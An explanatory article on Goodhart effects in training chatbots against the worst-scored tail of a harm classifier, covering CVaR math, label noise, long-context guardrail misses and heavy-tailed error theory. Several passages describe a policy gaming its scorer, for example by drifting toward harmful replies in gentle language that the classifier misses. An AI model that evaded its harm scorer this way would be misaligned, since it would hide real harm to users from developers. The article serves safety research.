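# Goodhart effects when optimizing the tail of a learned harm classifier

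## What does it mean to train a chatbot on the tail of a harm score?

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that reads text and returns a number for how harmful it is. Companies that build chatbots use these classifiers to block bad outputs. They can also use the scores in training, to make harmful replies rarer. A developer who worries mainly about rare, severe harm may train only on the conversations with the worst scores. But classifiers make mistakes, and when training relies on a few extreme scores, any errors in those scores affect what the chatbot learns. Researchers discuss such problems as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is the principle that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it measured once somebody optimizes it.

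Training targets the tail rather than the average because the worst conversations are rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. These percentages describe the users' state, not harm caused by the chatbot. Still, at 800 million weekly users, the figure Sharma and colleagues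 cite for ChatGPT, they come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

Cases this rare barely affect an average. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand does harm of size 1 and the other 999 do harm of size 0.01 each. Reducing the severe case to 0.01 lowers the average by 0.00099. Reducing the harm in each of the others by a tenth lowers it slightly more, by 0.000999, so a developer who minimizes the average has no reason to prefer the first change. User ratings don't correct for this either. In the feedback data that Sharma and colleagues studied, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline.

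### Fine-tuning against a harm score

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and these probabilities determine how likely each possible reply is. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Here, the policy is the language model being trained.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on example texts. They then show people pairs of replies, record which they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the fine-tuned model, called the policy, writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the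 policy to make high-scoring replies more probable.

A harm scorer can replace the reward model in that last step or work alongside it. It may be a classifier, a "cost model" trained on human judgments of harm, or another language model acting as a judge. In each case it takes in a conversation and returns a number. True harm, the damage that a conversation does to people, never enters the computation; the scorer only estimates it. With a harm score in place of a reward, the training algorithm minimizes

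average harm score + β × (drift from the starting model).

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice the algorithm computes it word by word. If the trained policy makes a word twice as likely as the starting model did, the penalty for that word is β times the logarithm of 2, about 0.69β. The penalty keeps the text fluent and close to the kind of writing on which the scorer is reliable. Chaudhary and colleagues let β vary. A controller raises it when the policy's drift from the starting model exceeds a target and lowers it when the drift is below the target, by at most 2% per update. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so a change that removes harm is penalized as much as an equally large change that only lowers the score.

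### The tail threshold and CVaR

A tail objective gives extra or exclusive weight to the worst-scored conversations. The standard one is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which Rockafellar and Uryasev brought into optimization in 2000 for managing financial losses. To use it, a developer picks a risk level α, the share of conversations that should count as the tail, for example 1%. The tail threshold is the score at which the worst α share begins; in finance it goes by the name value-at-risk. CVaR is the average score within that share. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, define both for losses, which run in the same direction as harm. Writing H for the score of a randomly drawn conversation and t for the tail threshold,

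CVaR = E[ H | H ≥ t ],

where E stands for the average and the bar means "given that".

Ten conversations are enough to see how it works. Let their harm scores be 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and let α be 30%, so that the tail holds three of them. The tail threshold is 0.50, and CVaR is the average of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, which is 0.70. The average over all ten is 0.27. Two possible improvements to the policy then rank differently under the two measures:

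| Scores | Average | CVaR (α = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| The seven lowest scores fall to 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| The worst score falls from 0.90 to 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

Cleaning up the seven mild conversations lowers the average harm score more than repairing the worst one does, but only repairing the worst one lowers CVaR.

The threshold alone would make a poor objective because, as Kisiala (2015) points out in *Conditional Value-at-Risk*, value-at-risk does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. If the worst score rose from 0.90 to 0.99, the threshold would stay at 0.50 while CVaR would go up. Kisiala also gives the rule for a tail that includes only part of a conversation. At α = 25%, the tail holds two and a half conversations, so the one at the threshold counts half, and CVaR is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.25) / 2.5 = 0.74.

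An equivalent formula, also from Rockafellar and Uryasev, makes the later algebra easier:

CVaR = the minimum over u of { u + E[ max(H − u, 0) ] / α }.

Here u is a trial threshold, and max(H − u, 0) is the amount by which a score exceeds u, or zero if it doesn't. The tail threshold is a value of u that attains the minimum. In the example, the excesses over 0.50 are 0.40, 0.20 and 0. Their average over all ten conversations is 0.06, and 0.50 + 0.06 / 0.30 is again 0.70.

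### What the training signal contains

Investors can minimize CVaR with the formula above because their choice of portfolio generally leaves asset prices alone. A chatbot is different, since changing the policy changes which conversations occur. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a gradient for this situation and tried it on a controller for the game Tetris. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest; training steps the opposite way to lower it. Tamar and colleagues worked with rewards, where low values are the bad ones. With the sign turned round for harm, their result reads

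gradient of CVaR = E[ (H − t) × ∇ log π | H ≥ t ],

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the reply and ∇ log π is the direction that makes this reply more likely.

During training, the algorithm samples N conversations, sorts them by harm score, and uses the lowest score in the worst α share as its estimate of t. It discards every conversation below that score. It weights each remaining conversation by its excess over the threshold, then updates the policy to make those replies less likely, in proportion to their weights. Among the ten conversations above, the one scored 0.90 gets weight 0.40, the one scored 0.70 gets 0.20, and the other eight, including the one at the threshold, contribute nothing.

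The subtraction of t follows from the definition. When the policy changes, the probabilities of the conversations in the tail change, so the tail's boundary must move to keep its share at exactly α. This constraint fixes the size of the boundary's effect, and combining it with the direct effect turns H into H − t. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer may subtract any constant from the score without changing the expected gradient, but CVaR requires subtracting the threshold t. Applying the ordinary method to the worst α share of samples gives a wrong gradient, and Tamar and colleagues construct a case in which the error is arbitrarily large.

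At any given moment, CVaR training is ordinary training on an altered score, in which everything under the threshold counts as zero. Replies scored 0.02 and 0.49 then count as equally harmless. When training makes tail replies less likely, other replies must become more likely, and the harm term has no effect on how that probability is divided among replies below the threshold. The division depends only on the KL penalty and, if the developer includes one, a reward for helpfulness.

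Training on the tail discards most of the data, so it requires more samples. Deo and Murthy show that the number needed grows in proportion to 1/α. They cite a portfolio of 100 stocks for which, at α = 1/40, an investor would need about 14 years of observations to come within 10% of the best achievable CVaR. For a chatbot with α = 1%, a batch of 1,000 conversations leaves ten in the tail, one of which sets the threshold and so has weight zero. A batch of 100 leaves only one conversation, which sets its own threshold, so the estimated gradient is zero. Developers can ease the shortage with importance sampling, which means drawing risky prompts more often than they occur in reality and then weighting them down to compensate. However, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still describes gradients of this type as the common practical approach and the number of samples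 they need as the main obstacle.

### Probability of harm and severity of harm

Many classifiers score the probability that a text is harmful, or that a reader would call it harmful, whereas the argument for a tail objective assumed that a high score means severe harm. For some toxicity classifiers, a score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would find the text toxic. Google's *Safety settings*, part of the documentation for its Gemini models, states that the filters rate and block content by its probability of being unsafe, not by its severity. It compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first may have a higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader might consider the second more severe.

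When the score is a probability, the worst-scored 1% of conversations are the ones rated most likely to be harmful, which may not be the ones that would do the most damage. In a hypothetical example, a crude insult scores 0.97 and would do 1 unit of damage if harmful. A calm reply that encourages a user's delusional plan would do 50 units if harmful, but it scores only 0.40 because the scorer's training data contained few such texts. Multiplying probability by damage gives an expected harm of 0.97 for the insult and 20 for the calm reply. If training targets only conversations that score above 0.90, it suppresses the insult and leaves the calm reply unaddressed.

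CVaR also changes meaning when it is computed from a harm classifier's scores. If the classifier is well calibrated, so that nine in ten texts scored 0.9 are harmful, the average score in the tail is the share of tail conversations that are harmful to any degree. This differs from the average damage in the worst cases, which a developer concerned with severe harm wanted to reduce.

Some scorers do report more than certainty. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that score the probability of harm and its severity separately. AWS's *Score definitions* uses "severity" more narrowly, to mean how strongly content matches a harm category rather than how sure the underlying model is. A strong match with the category "insults" may still do little damage. A developer who wants the tail to contain the most harmful conversations therefore needs a scorer trained on labels that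 grade damage, and has to check this for each scorer, because a score called "severity" may measure something else.

### Yes/no labels

The limiting case is a scorer that returns only 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Let p be the harm rate, the share of conversations labelled 1. For a trial threshold u between 0 and 1, the excess is 1 − u for a conversation labelled harmful and 0 for the rest, so the expression to minimize becomes

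u + p(1 − u)/α = p/α + u(1 − p/α).

This expression is a straight line in u between 0 and 1. If p is below α, the line slopes upward, so the minimum is at u = 0 and CVaR equals p/α. If p is above α, the line slopes downward, so the minimum is at u = 1 and CVaR equals 1. Values of u outside this range make the expression larger.

Counting gives the same answer. Suppose there are 10,000 conversations and α = 1%, so the tail contains 100 of them. If the scorer labels 40 conversations harmful, the tail contains those 40 and 60 labeled harmless, and CVaR is 0.4. If it labels 300 harmful, the whole tail is harmful and CVaR is 1. Cutting the 300 to 200 would be a real improvement, but CVaR would stay at 1. When the flagged fraction p is above α, the tail threshold is 1, no score exceeds it, and the policy receives no signal about harm. When p is below α, the threshold is 0, every flagged conversation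 exceeds it by 1, and the gradient is that of the plain average divided by α.

Dividing by α weakens the KL penalty relative to the harm term. Minimizing p/α plus β times the drift selects the same policy as minimizing p plus αβ times the drift. If a developer switches from the average to CVaR at α = 1% and leaves β alone, the only effect is to make the penalty a hundred times weaker.

Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, places this in a wider pattern in which optimizing one criterion also optimizes another. Holland credits Zhai and colleagues (2021) with showing that, for losses that take only two values, any model that minimizes the error rate also minimizes CVaR. Holland's appendix separates two cases. If even the best available model has an error rate above α, CVaR is 1 for every model and cannot rank them. If even the worst has an error rate of at most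 α, the models with the lowest CVaR are exactly those with the lowest average loss.

The signal can also fade when scores are not strictly yes or no. If more than a fraction α of conversations score close to 0.99, the worst scores exceed the threshold only in the third decimal place. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a vanishing signal in a navigation task. The agent had begun to take a long, successful path in up to half of its episodes, but the CVaR method uses only the worst episodes, so it ignored the successes, and its gradient was exactly zero. The paper proposes starting with a loose risk level and tightening it gradually, and Chaudhary and colleagues applied that schedule to language models. The schedule helps the policy find good replies early on, but it does not add distinctions that the scorer fails to make. With yes/no labels, the final objective is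 therefore still either a rescaled average or a constant.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

What CVaR adds to ordinary training depends on fine differences among the highest scores. Whether those differences are reliable is a general question about proxies. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for control. Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* split the idea into four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each a simple formal model. In the 2018 paper's usage, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. For a harm scorer, the goal is low true harm and the proxy is a low score.

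Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting on a noisy measure also selects its errors. In the simple model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. A case with a very high measured value probably has a high true value, but probably also a large positive error, so its true value is on average less extreme than its measured value. The post's example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Tall people play better on average, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches tall. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure and say that the measure and the goal diverge in the tail. Their model of selection, in which a regulator admits only cases whose measured value passes a cut-off, has the same form as a tail threshold.

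In harm training, the policy learns to avoid the selected conversations, so some training effort may go to false alarms, harmless conversations that the scorer rates as harmful. Tail training can still be useful despite these errors. *Goodhart Taxonomy* rates regressional Goodhart as the most benign of the four effects because a case with a higher measured value is still likely to have a higher true value. If the scorer's errors were pure noise of the kind in the model, the worst-scored conversations would still be more harmful on average than the others, and training on them would reduce true harm, though by less than the fall in the score suggests.

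Adversarial Goodhart occurs when whatever is being measured adapts to the measure and exploits its weaknesses. In the basketball example, aspiring players lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the measure's failure to an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's, and they include cases where the regulator's own incentive causes the problem. They call these the cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Reinforcement learning resembles the bounty because the score is the incentive, and the policy changes in whatever way improves the score.

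Whether adversarial Goodhart requires a capable or scheming model depends on how strictly the term is defined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves it for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and describes such effects as unlikely in its own experiments because the models of the time were too weak for adversarial strategies. Under a broader definition, which fits the bounty story, the policy only has to adapt to the scorer. It can drift toward phrasings that the scorer underrates without any plan to do so, because training makes low-scoring replies more common.

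The other two variants are extremal and causal Goodhart. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes cases into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a person practises basketball to grow taller.

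With a tail objective, regressional error is present in the first batch, before the policy has changed. Adversarial error builds up during training, as each update moves the policy toward replies that score lower, whether or not they do less harm.

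## Why do a scorer's mistakes gather in the worst-scored conversations?

Regressional Goodhart would bring false alarms into the tail even if a scorer made equally large errors on every conversation. Real scorers also tend to be least reliable on severe harm, which a tail objective is meant to reduce. They have few examples of it to learn from, and labelers disagree about those examples. The relevant conversations can be long, and training the policy leads it to write replies unlike those in the scorer's training data.

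### Few examples of severe harm

The shares of users quoted earlier look larger than the shares of messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of messages indicate possible psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A developer who labelled 10,000 randomly chosen messages would expect to find about one that suggests psychosis or mania and five that suggest suicidal thoughts or intent. Only some of the chatbot's replies to these messages would be harmful, so examples of harm are even rarer.

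Developers therefore look for hard cases on purpose. OpenAI tests its models on conversations selected because they are likely to draw undesired responses, and it warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. Such a collection gives a scorer more examples of severe harm to train on, but only of the kinds that somebody thought to look for. It can also make the scorer overestimate how common harm is. If half of the training examples are harmful, the scorer's probabilities will be far too high on ordinary conversations until the developer recalibrates them.

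### Raters who disagree

Even with enough examples, someone has to decide which ones are harmful. OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If every response has a correct label, and two clinicians make mistakes independently and equally often, then 74% agreement means each is wrong on about 15% of responses.

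However, their disagreements may not be independent mistakes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four language models to invented mental-health prompts. They used a shared five-point rubric, after training on it together for 90 minutes. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies, was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor agreement.

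The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous cases. The average deviation between raters was 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal ideation and 0.46 for replies about ADHD. It was also slightly higher for high-severity prompts (0.55) than for low-severity (0.51) or moderate ones (0.50).

Much of the disagreement came from different standards. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for how clearly they acknowledged the limits of an AI system, and explained in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. A colleague gave 170 replies a 4 on the same criterion, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. If a developer averages these two ratings, the scorer learns to predict a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought correct. More raters would make the average more stable but wouldn't settle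 which standard is right. Three psychiatrists can't represent a profession, but their ratings show that label errors on severe cases need not be random.

Jafari and colleagues collected separate ratings of how probable and how severe a harm was, but the two correlated at 0.91. A scorer trained on such labels would have little information for distinguishing severe harms from likely ones.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) validated VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots, against experienced clinicians who followed a rigorous coding process. The language models' ratings aligned with the clinicians' ratings, which suggests that a narrow, well-defined task reduces scoring errors. The language-model judge overestimated risk about as often as it underestimated it, but these errors still distort a tail objective because the overestimated conversations rise to the top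 of the ranking.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was. Two clinicians' ratings of the same item correlated at 0.41, while a clinician's and a language-model judge's correlated at 0.49. The judge may have captured what the clinicians had in common without some of their individual quirks. But a correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation in a clinician's ratings unexplained.

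### Long conversations

Developers train and test most guardrails (classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs) on short texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful and harmless texts inside Wikipedia passages and ran 15 guardrails on the result. As the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful texts that the guardrails caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. The share of harmless texts that they correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points, so the added length mainly caused misses.

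Guardrails may miss more harmful text in long inputs because they handle length badly in general, or because harmless material dilutes the harmful part. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when the filler came from Wikipedia, but from 85% to 68% when it consisted of copies of the harmful text, so most of the loss came from dilution. Measurements inside six of the guardrails are consistent with this. As the Wikipedia text grew, the models' attention to the harmful passage, meaning the weight it receives when the model computes its answer, fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level. The guardrails differed greatly. One lost 15 points, while another went from catching 86% of harmful texts to catching almost none.

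General-purpose language models show a similar pattern. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested how well they found toxic, offensive or hateful sentences in long prompts. The models found a smaller share of these sentences as the number of harmless ones grew.

Conversations differ from Wikipedia text with a harmful passage inserted. A long exchange about a delusion may return to the same theme many times, which would reduce dilution. It may also contain no single passage that looks harmful by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes warning signs that are subtle, spread across messages, or recognizable only in the light of an earlier conversation. The results of Chen and colleagues probably apply best to one bad reply in a long, otherwise harmless chat, and less well to harm that builds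 up gradually, which could be easier or harder to detect.

### Replies unlike the scorer's training data

A scorer learns from texts written before the policy began to change. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that the policy's responses gradually move away from this training data during reinforcement learning, which can make scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit. *EvoRS* (2026) adds that a scorer that is accurate on a fixed set of texts may still be unable to distinguish between the changed policy's replies.

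*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows what such a failure can look like. It trained a model to answer medical questions, scored the answers against a list of criteria, and tracked an independent score on questions outside the training set. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the independent score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training-style score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. These scores measured answer quality, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about harm scorers.

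*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives good evidence that a scorer can stay accurate as the policy changes, at least over a short run. It trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, using a language-model judge whose probabilities matched how often answers were correct. At each of the 100 training steps, the judge's average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, measured against an answer key on all 25,600 answers the model gave. However, developers have no answer key for harm, and a small average gap could hide large errors in the worst-scored 1%.

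### High scores and false alarms

Now suppose that the scorer has none of these weaknesses and that its errors are pure noise:

score = true harm + error.

Suppose true harm and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is their sum, so it has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1% of any normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst-scored 1% of conversations has an average score of 1.41 × 2.67 ≈ 3.77. Because harm and error have equal variance, each contributes half of a given score on average. The average score in this tail therefore consists of about 1.88 of true harm and 1.88 of error.

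| | α = 10% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the scored tail | 2.48 | 3.77 |
| Average true harm in the scored tail | 1.24 | 1.88 |
| Average true harm of the truly worst conversations | 1.75 | 2.67 |
| Share of the truly worst that are in the scored tail | 47% | 27% |
| Correlation of score and true harm within the scored tail | 0.38 | 0.30 |

When α falls from 10% to 1%, the average true harm in the tail rises from 1.24 to 1.88. But the average error rises just as much, and the tail contains a smaller share of the conversations the developer wanted to find. Of 10,000 conversations, 100 are in the scored tail at α = 1%, and only about 27 of those are among the 100 most harmful. The other roughly 73 of the most harmful conversations score below the tail threshold, so the CVaR gradient gives them no weight.

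The gradient also depends on the order of scores within the tail, because it weights each conversation by its excess over the threshold. Score and true harm correlate at 0.71 across all conversations but only 0.30 within the worst-scored 1%, where the scores differ less but the noise remains.

A better scorer reduces the loss. If r is the correlation between score and true harm across all conversations, the average true harm in the worst-scored 1% is 2.67 × r. At r = 0.9, it would be 2.40, fairly close to the best possible 2.67.

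### When most flags are wrong

In the normal model, harm is a matter of degree, and most conversations in the scored tail are more harmful than average. False alarms can make up a much larger share of the tail when harm is rare and the scorer gives only yes/no labels. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and the scorer flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It then flags 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 8% of the flags are right.

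With α = 2%, every flagged conversation falls in the tail. Yes/no labels give each one the same weight in the gradient, so harmless conversations receive about 92% of the total weight. Suppose training then removes nine tenths of the harm that the scorer catches and leaves the number of false alarms unchanged. Only 90 of the 10,080 conversations still flagged are harmful, which is under 1%, so almost all the weight now falls on harmless ones. The 100 harmful conversations that the scorer missed never receive any weight.

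The scorer in this example is not especially bad. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that messages suggesting psychosis or mania are also one in 10,000. At that rate, a scorer that catches 90% of these messages could wrongly flag only about 9 in every 100,000 others for half of its flags to be right.

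The outcome could be better or worse than in this count. A scorer with graded scores may rank most of the harmful conversations above most of the false alarms, and a small α would then exclude many of the false alarms. Training may also change the number of false alarms, since it pushes the policy away from harmless text that the scorer flags. The policy may then avoid certain subjects or words altogether, which the detoxification experiments in the next section help to assess.

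### Low scores and misses

The objective selects conversations with high harm scores, which favours false alarms. The policy update then makes low-scoring replies more likely, including harmful ones that the scorer missed.

The normal model also produces the opposite error at the low end of the scores. The lowest-scored 1% of conversations have an average score of −3.77 but an average true harm of −1.88. They are less harmful than the average conversation, but their scores understate their harm. This is another reason why a fall in the score overstates the fall in true harm.

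A small example shows how the probability can move. Suppose that a policy has four possible replies to a prompt:

| Reply | Harmful? | Flagged? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and sensible | No | No | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Sensible, with alarming words | No | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Bluntly harmful | Yes | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Harmful, in gentle language | Yes | No | 0.20 | 0.33 |

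Training removes the two flagged replies. If only the KL penalty determines how the freed probability is redistributed, the two remaining replies gain it in proportion to their starting probabilities. The share of flagged replies falls from 40% to zero, but the share of harmful replies falls only from 40% to 33%. The gentle harmful reply becomes more common without the policy having learned to deceive the scorer.

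This outcome isn't inevitable, because a language model produces all its replies with the same parameters, whereas the example treats them as separate options. A change that makes blunt harmful replies less likely may also make gentle ones less likely, if the model produces both in similar ways. Selecting low scores can make misses more common, but experiments are needed to tell whether it does.

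### When a smaller tail stops helping

In the normal model, choosing a smaller α still selects more harmful conversations, but this doesn't hold for every kind of error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a measure that equals a goal plus an independent error. They kept only the top α share by measured value and examined how the correlation between measure and goal within that group changes as α shrinks. They call the Goodhart effect weak if the correlation goes to zero, because further selection achieves nothing, and strong if it becomes negative, because further selection makes things worse.

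A tail objective picks conversations to find harmful ones, so here the measure is the harm score and the goal is true harm. The result then depends on how often very large errors occur in the score.

With normal errors and normally distributed harm, the correlation between score and true harm among conversations above the threshold approaches zero as the threshold rises, but so slowly that selection remains useful. With exponential errors and harm between 0 and 1, the correlation reaches exactly zero. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that once an error exceeds a given level, the average excess is the same whatever the level. Beyond a certain threshold, conversations that pass therefore exceed it by the same average amount, whatever their true harm, and raising it further removes harmful and harmless ones at the same rate.

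Power-law errors produce the strong effect. Under a power law, the probability of an error falls so slowly with its size that enormous errors are not very unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use an error whose probability density falls as 1/x^β, with β above 3. Once such an error exceeds a high level, the average excess is proportional to that level. For conversations with true harm g that pass a high threshold m, this gives

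average score = m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 3, conversations with no true harm that pass the threshold have an average score of 3 + 3/1.5 = 5, while those with the maximum harm of 1 average 3 + 2/1.5 = 4.33. A harmless conversation needs a larger error to pass, and when the required error is larger, the score tends to overshoot the threshold by more. Among the conversations that pass, the less harmful ones therefore score higher on average. As the threshold rises, the average true harm of the selected conversations eventually falls back to that of conversations picked at random.

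A high overall correlation offers little protection here. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a share smaller than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive, where r is the overall correlation. At r = 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995, far higher than any agreement with clinicians reported above.

The outcome reverses if harm has a heavier tail than error. If both also follow power laws, the correlation within the selected group goes to 1. A few conversations would then be so harmful that no plausible error could explain their scores. This is an argument for tail objectives, provided the scorer's output can reflect such extreme harm.

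Many harm scorers output a probability between 0 and 1. A harmless conversation can therefore score at most 1, so false alarms cannot have power-law errors. Misses can still be arbitrarily large if the damage has no upper limit, because a conversation that does enormous damage can still score 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a similar case, in which the goal has a long tail but the measure does not, so the error has the goal's long tail. For a scorer with limited output, the theory's worst cases therefore apply to the policy update, which favours low scores. A cost model without an upper limit could have extreme errors in both directions.

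The assumption that error and harm are independent is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues found that errors depended on length and fell mostly on harmful texts, while Jafari and colleagues found somewhat more disagreement on severe cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop this assumption in their last theorem. They construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Optimizing the measure then makes the goal infinitely bad. The corresponding danger for a chatbot is that the scorer underestimates the most severe harm by the largest amounts. Given the evidence on real scorers, it is plausible that error depends somewhat on severity, but the shape of the tail is still unknown.

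The theorems also describe a single selection from a fixed set of options, whereas training changes the conversations that the objective selects from. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate how badly a measure can fail when an algorithm affects its surroundings. They simulated a recommendation system with a measure that underestimated how easily users become addicted to its content. Over 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539. They present the simulation as a simplified illustration, not as evidence about real systems.

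*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from this mathematics, arguing that developers cannot know in advance when further optimization becomes harmful and that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. The first claim seems reasonable for harm scorers, since the error's tail is hard to observe before training. The second goes beyond what the theorems establish, since their results vary greatly with the tails. Developers can learn something by having people label conversations at several score levels and checking whether true harm still rises with the score, but this requires reliable labels for rare cases, which are scarce.

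### Estimation error in portfolio theory

Investors have used CVaR for longer than AI developers have, and finance researchers have studied how it behaves when the numbers are wrong. In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009) simulated returns on five assets from a known model. They used 50 months of these returns to choose the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR, then calculated its actual CVaR from the model.

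In 50 repetitions with normally distributed returns, the investor's estimates ranged from a monthly loss of 1.65% to 3.80%. The actual values ranged from 4.65% to 7.23%, so even the highest estimate was below the lowest actual value. Randomly chosen portfolios also looked slightly safer than they were, but optimization made the underestimate worse. A portfolio can have a low estimated CVaR because it is safe or because its bad months happen to be missing from the data, and optimization favors low estimates in either case. When Lim and colleagues added a small monthly chance of a heavy loss on all assets at once, the range of actual values became more than thirty times as wide. The published article, *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization* (2011), also concludes that optimization magnifies estimation errors and that heavier tails make the problem worse.

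Mistakes gather there largely because of the shortage of tail observations described earlier. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2018), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, simulated 250 daily returns on ten stocks and looked at the worst 5%. Portfolios with the same expected daily return of 0.1% had actual CVaRs between 1.3% and 4%, although each was optimal on its own simulated data. Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, considers CVaR's main deficiency to be that its estimates depend on the tail in a way nobody can quantify.

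These investors can't obtain more months of past returns, but a chatbot developer can generate and score more conversations, enough to estimate the scored CVaR very precisely. The extra conversations don't correct the scorer's own errors, because the same scorer will keep making the same mistakes. Data is also scarce when people check the scores by hand, since 250 labelled conversations would include only two or three from the worst-scored 1% unless the developer sampled the tail on purpose.

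*Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2019) reaches a more favourable conclusion about CVaR. It compares the risk an investor expects from an optimized position with the position's risk under the true model, and calls the optimization robust if this gap vanishes as the assumed model approaches the true one. In three standard investment problems, optimizing value-at-risk was not robust, while optimizing CVaR generally was. Value-at-risk ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold, so the optimal position can place large losses just beyond it. A slight model error can then move some of them across the threshold and make the measured risk jump. This sensitivity is a further reason to train on CVaR instead of on the tail threshold alone.

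The two findings are compatible because Embrechts and colleagues consider what happens as the model's error becomes small, whereas Lim and colleagues simulate an investor whose error is large because there is little data. The CVaR formula given earlier shows how small a harm scorer's error has to be. Changing a conversation's score changes its excess over a trial threshold by at most the same amount, and the formula divides the average excess by α. An average error of e in the scores can therefore change CVaR by up to e/α. Suppose every conversation is harmless and deserves a score of 0, but the scorer gives one in a thousand a score of 1. The average error is only 0.001, but at α = 1% it raises CVaR from 0 to 0.1.

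## What happened when language models were detoxified against a toxicity classifier?

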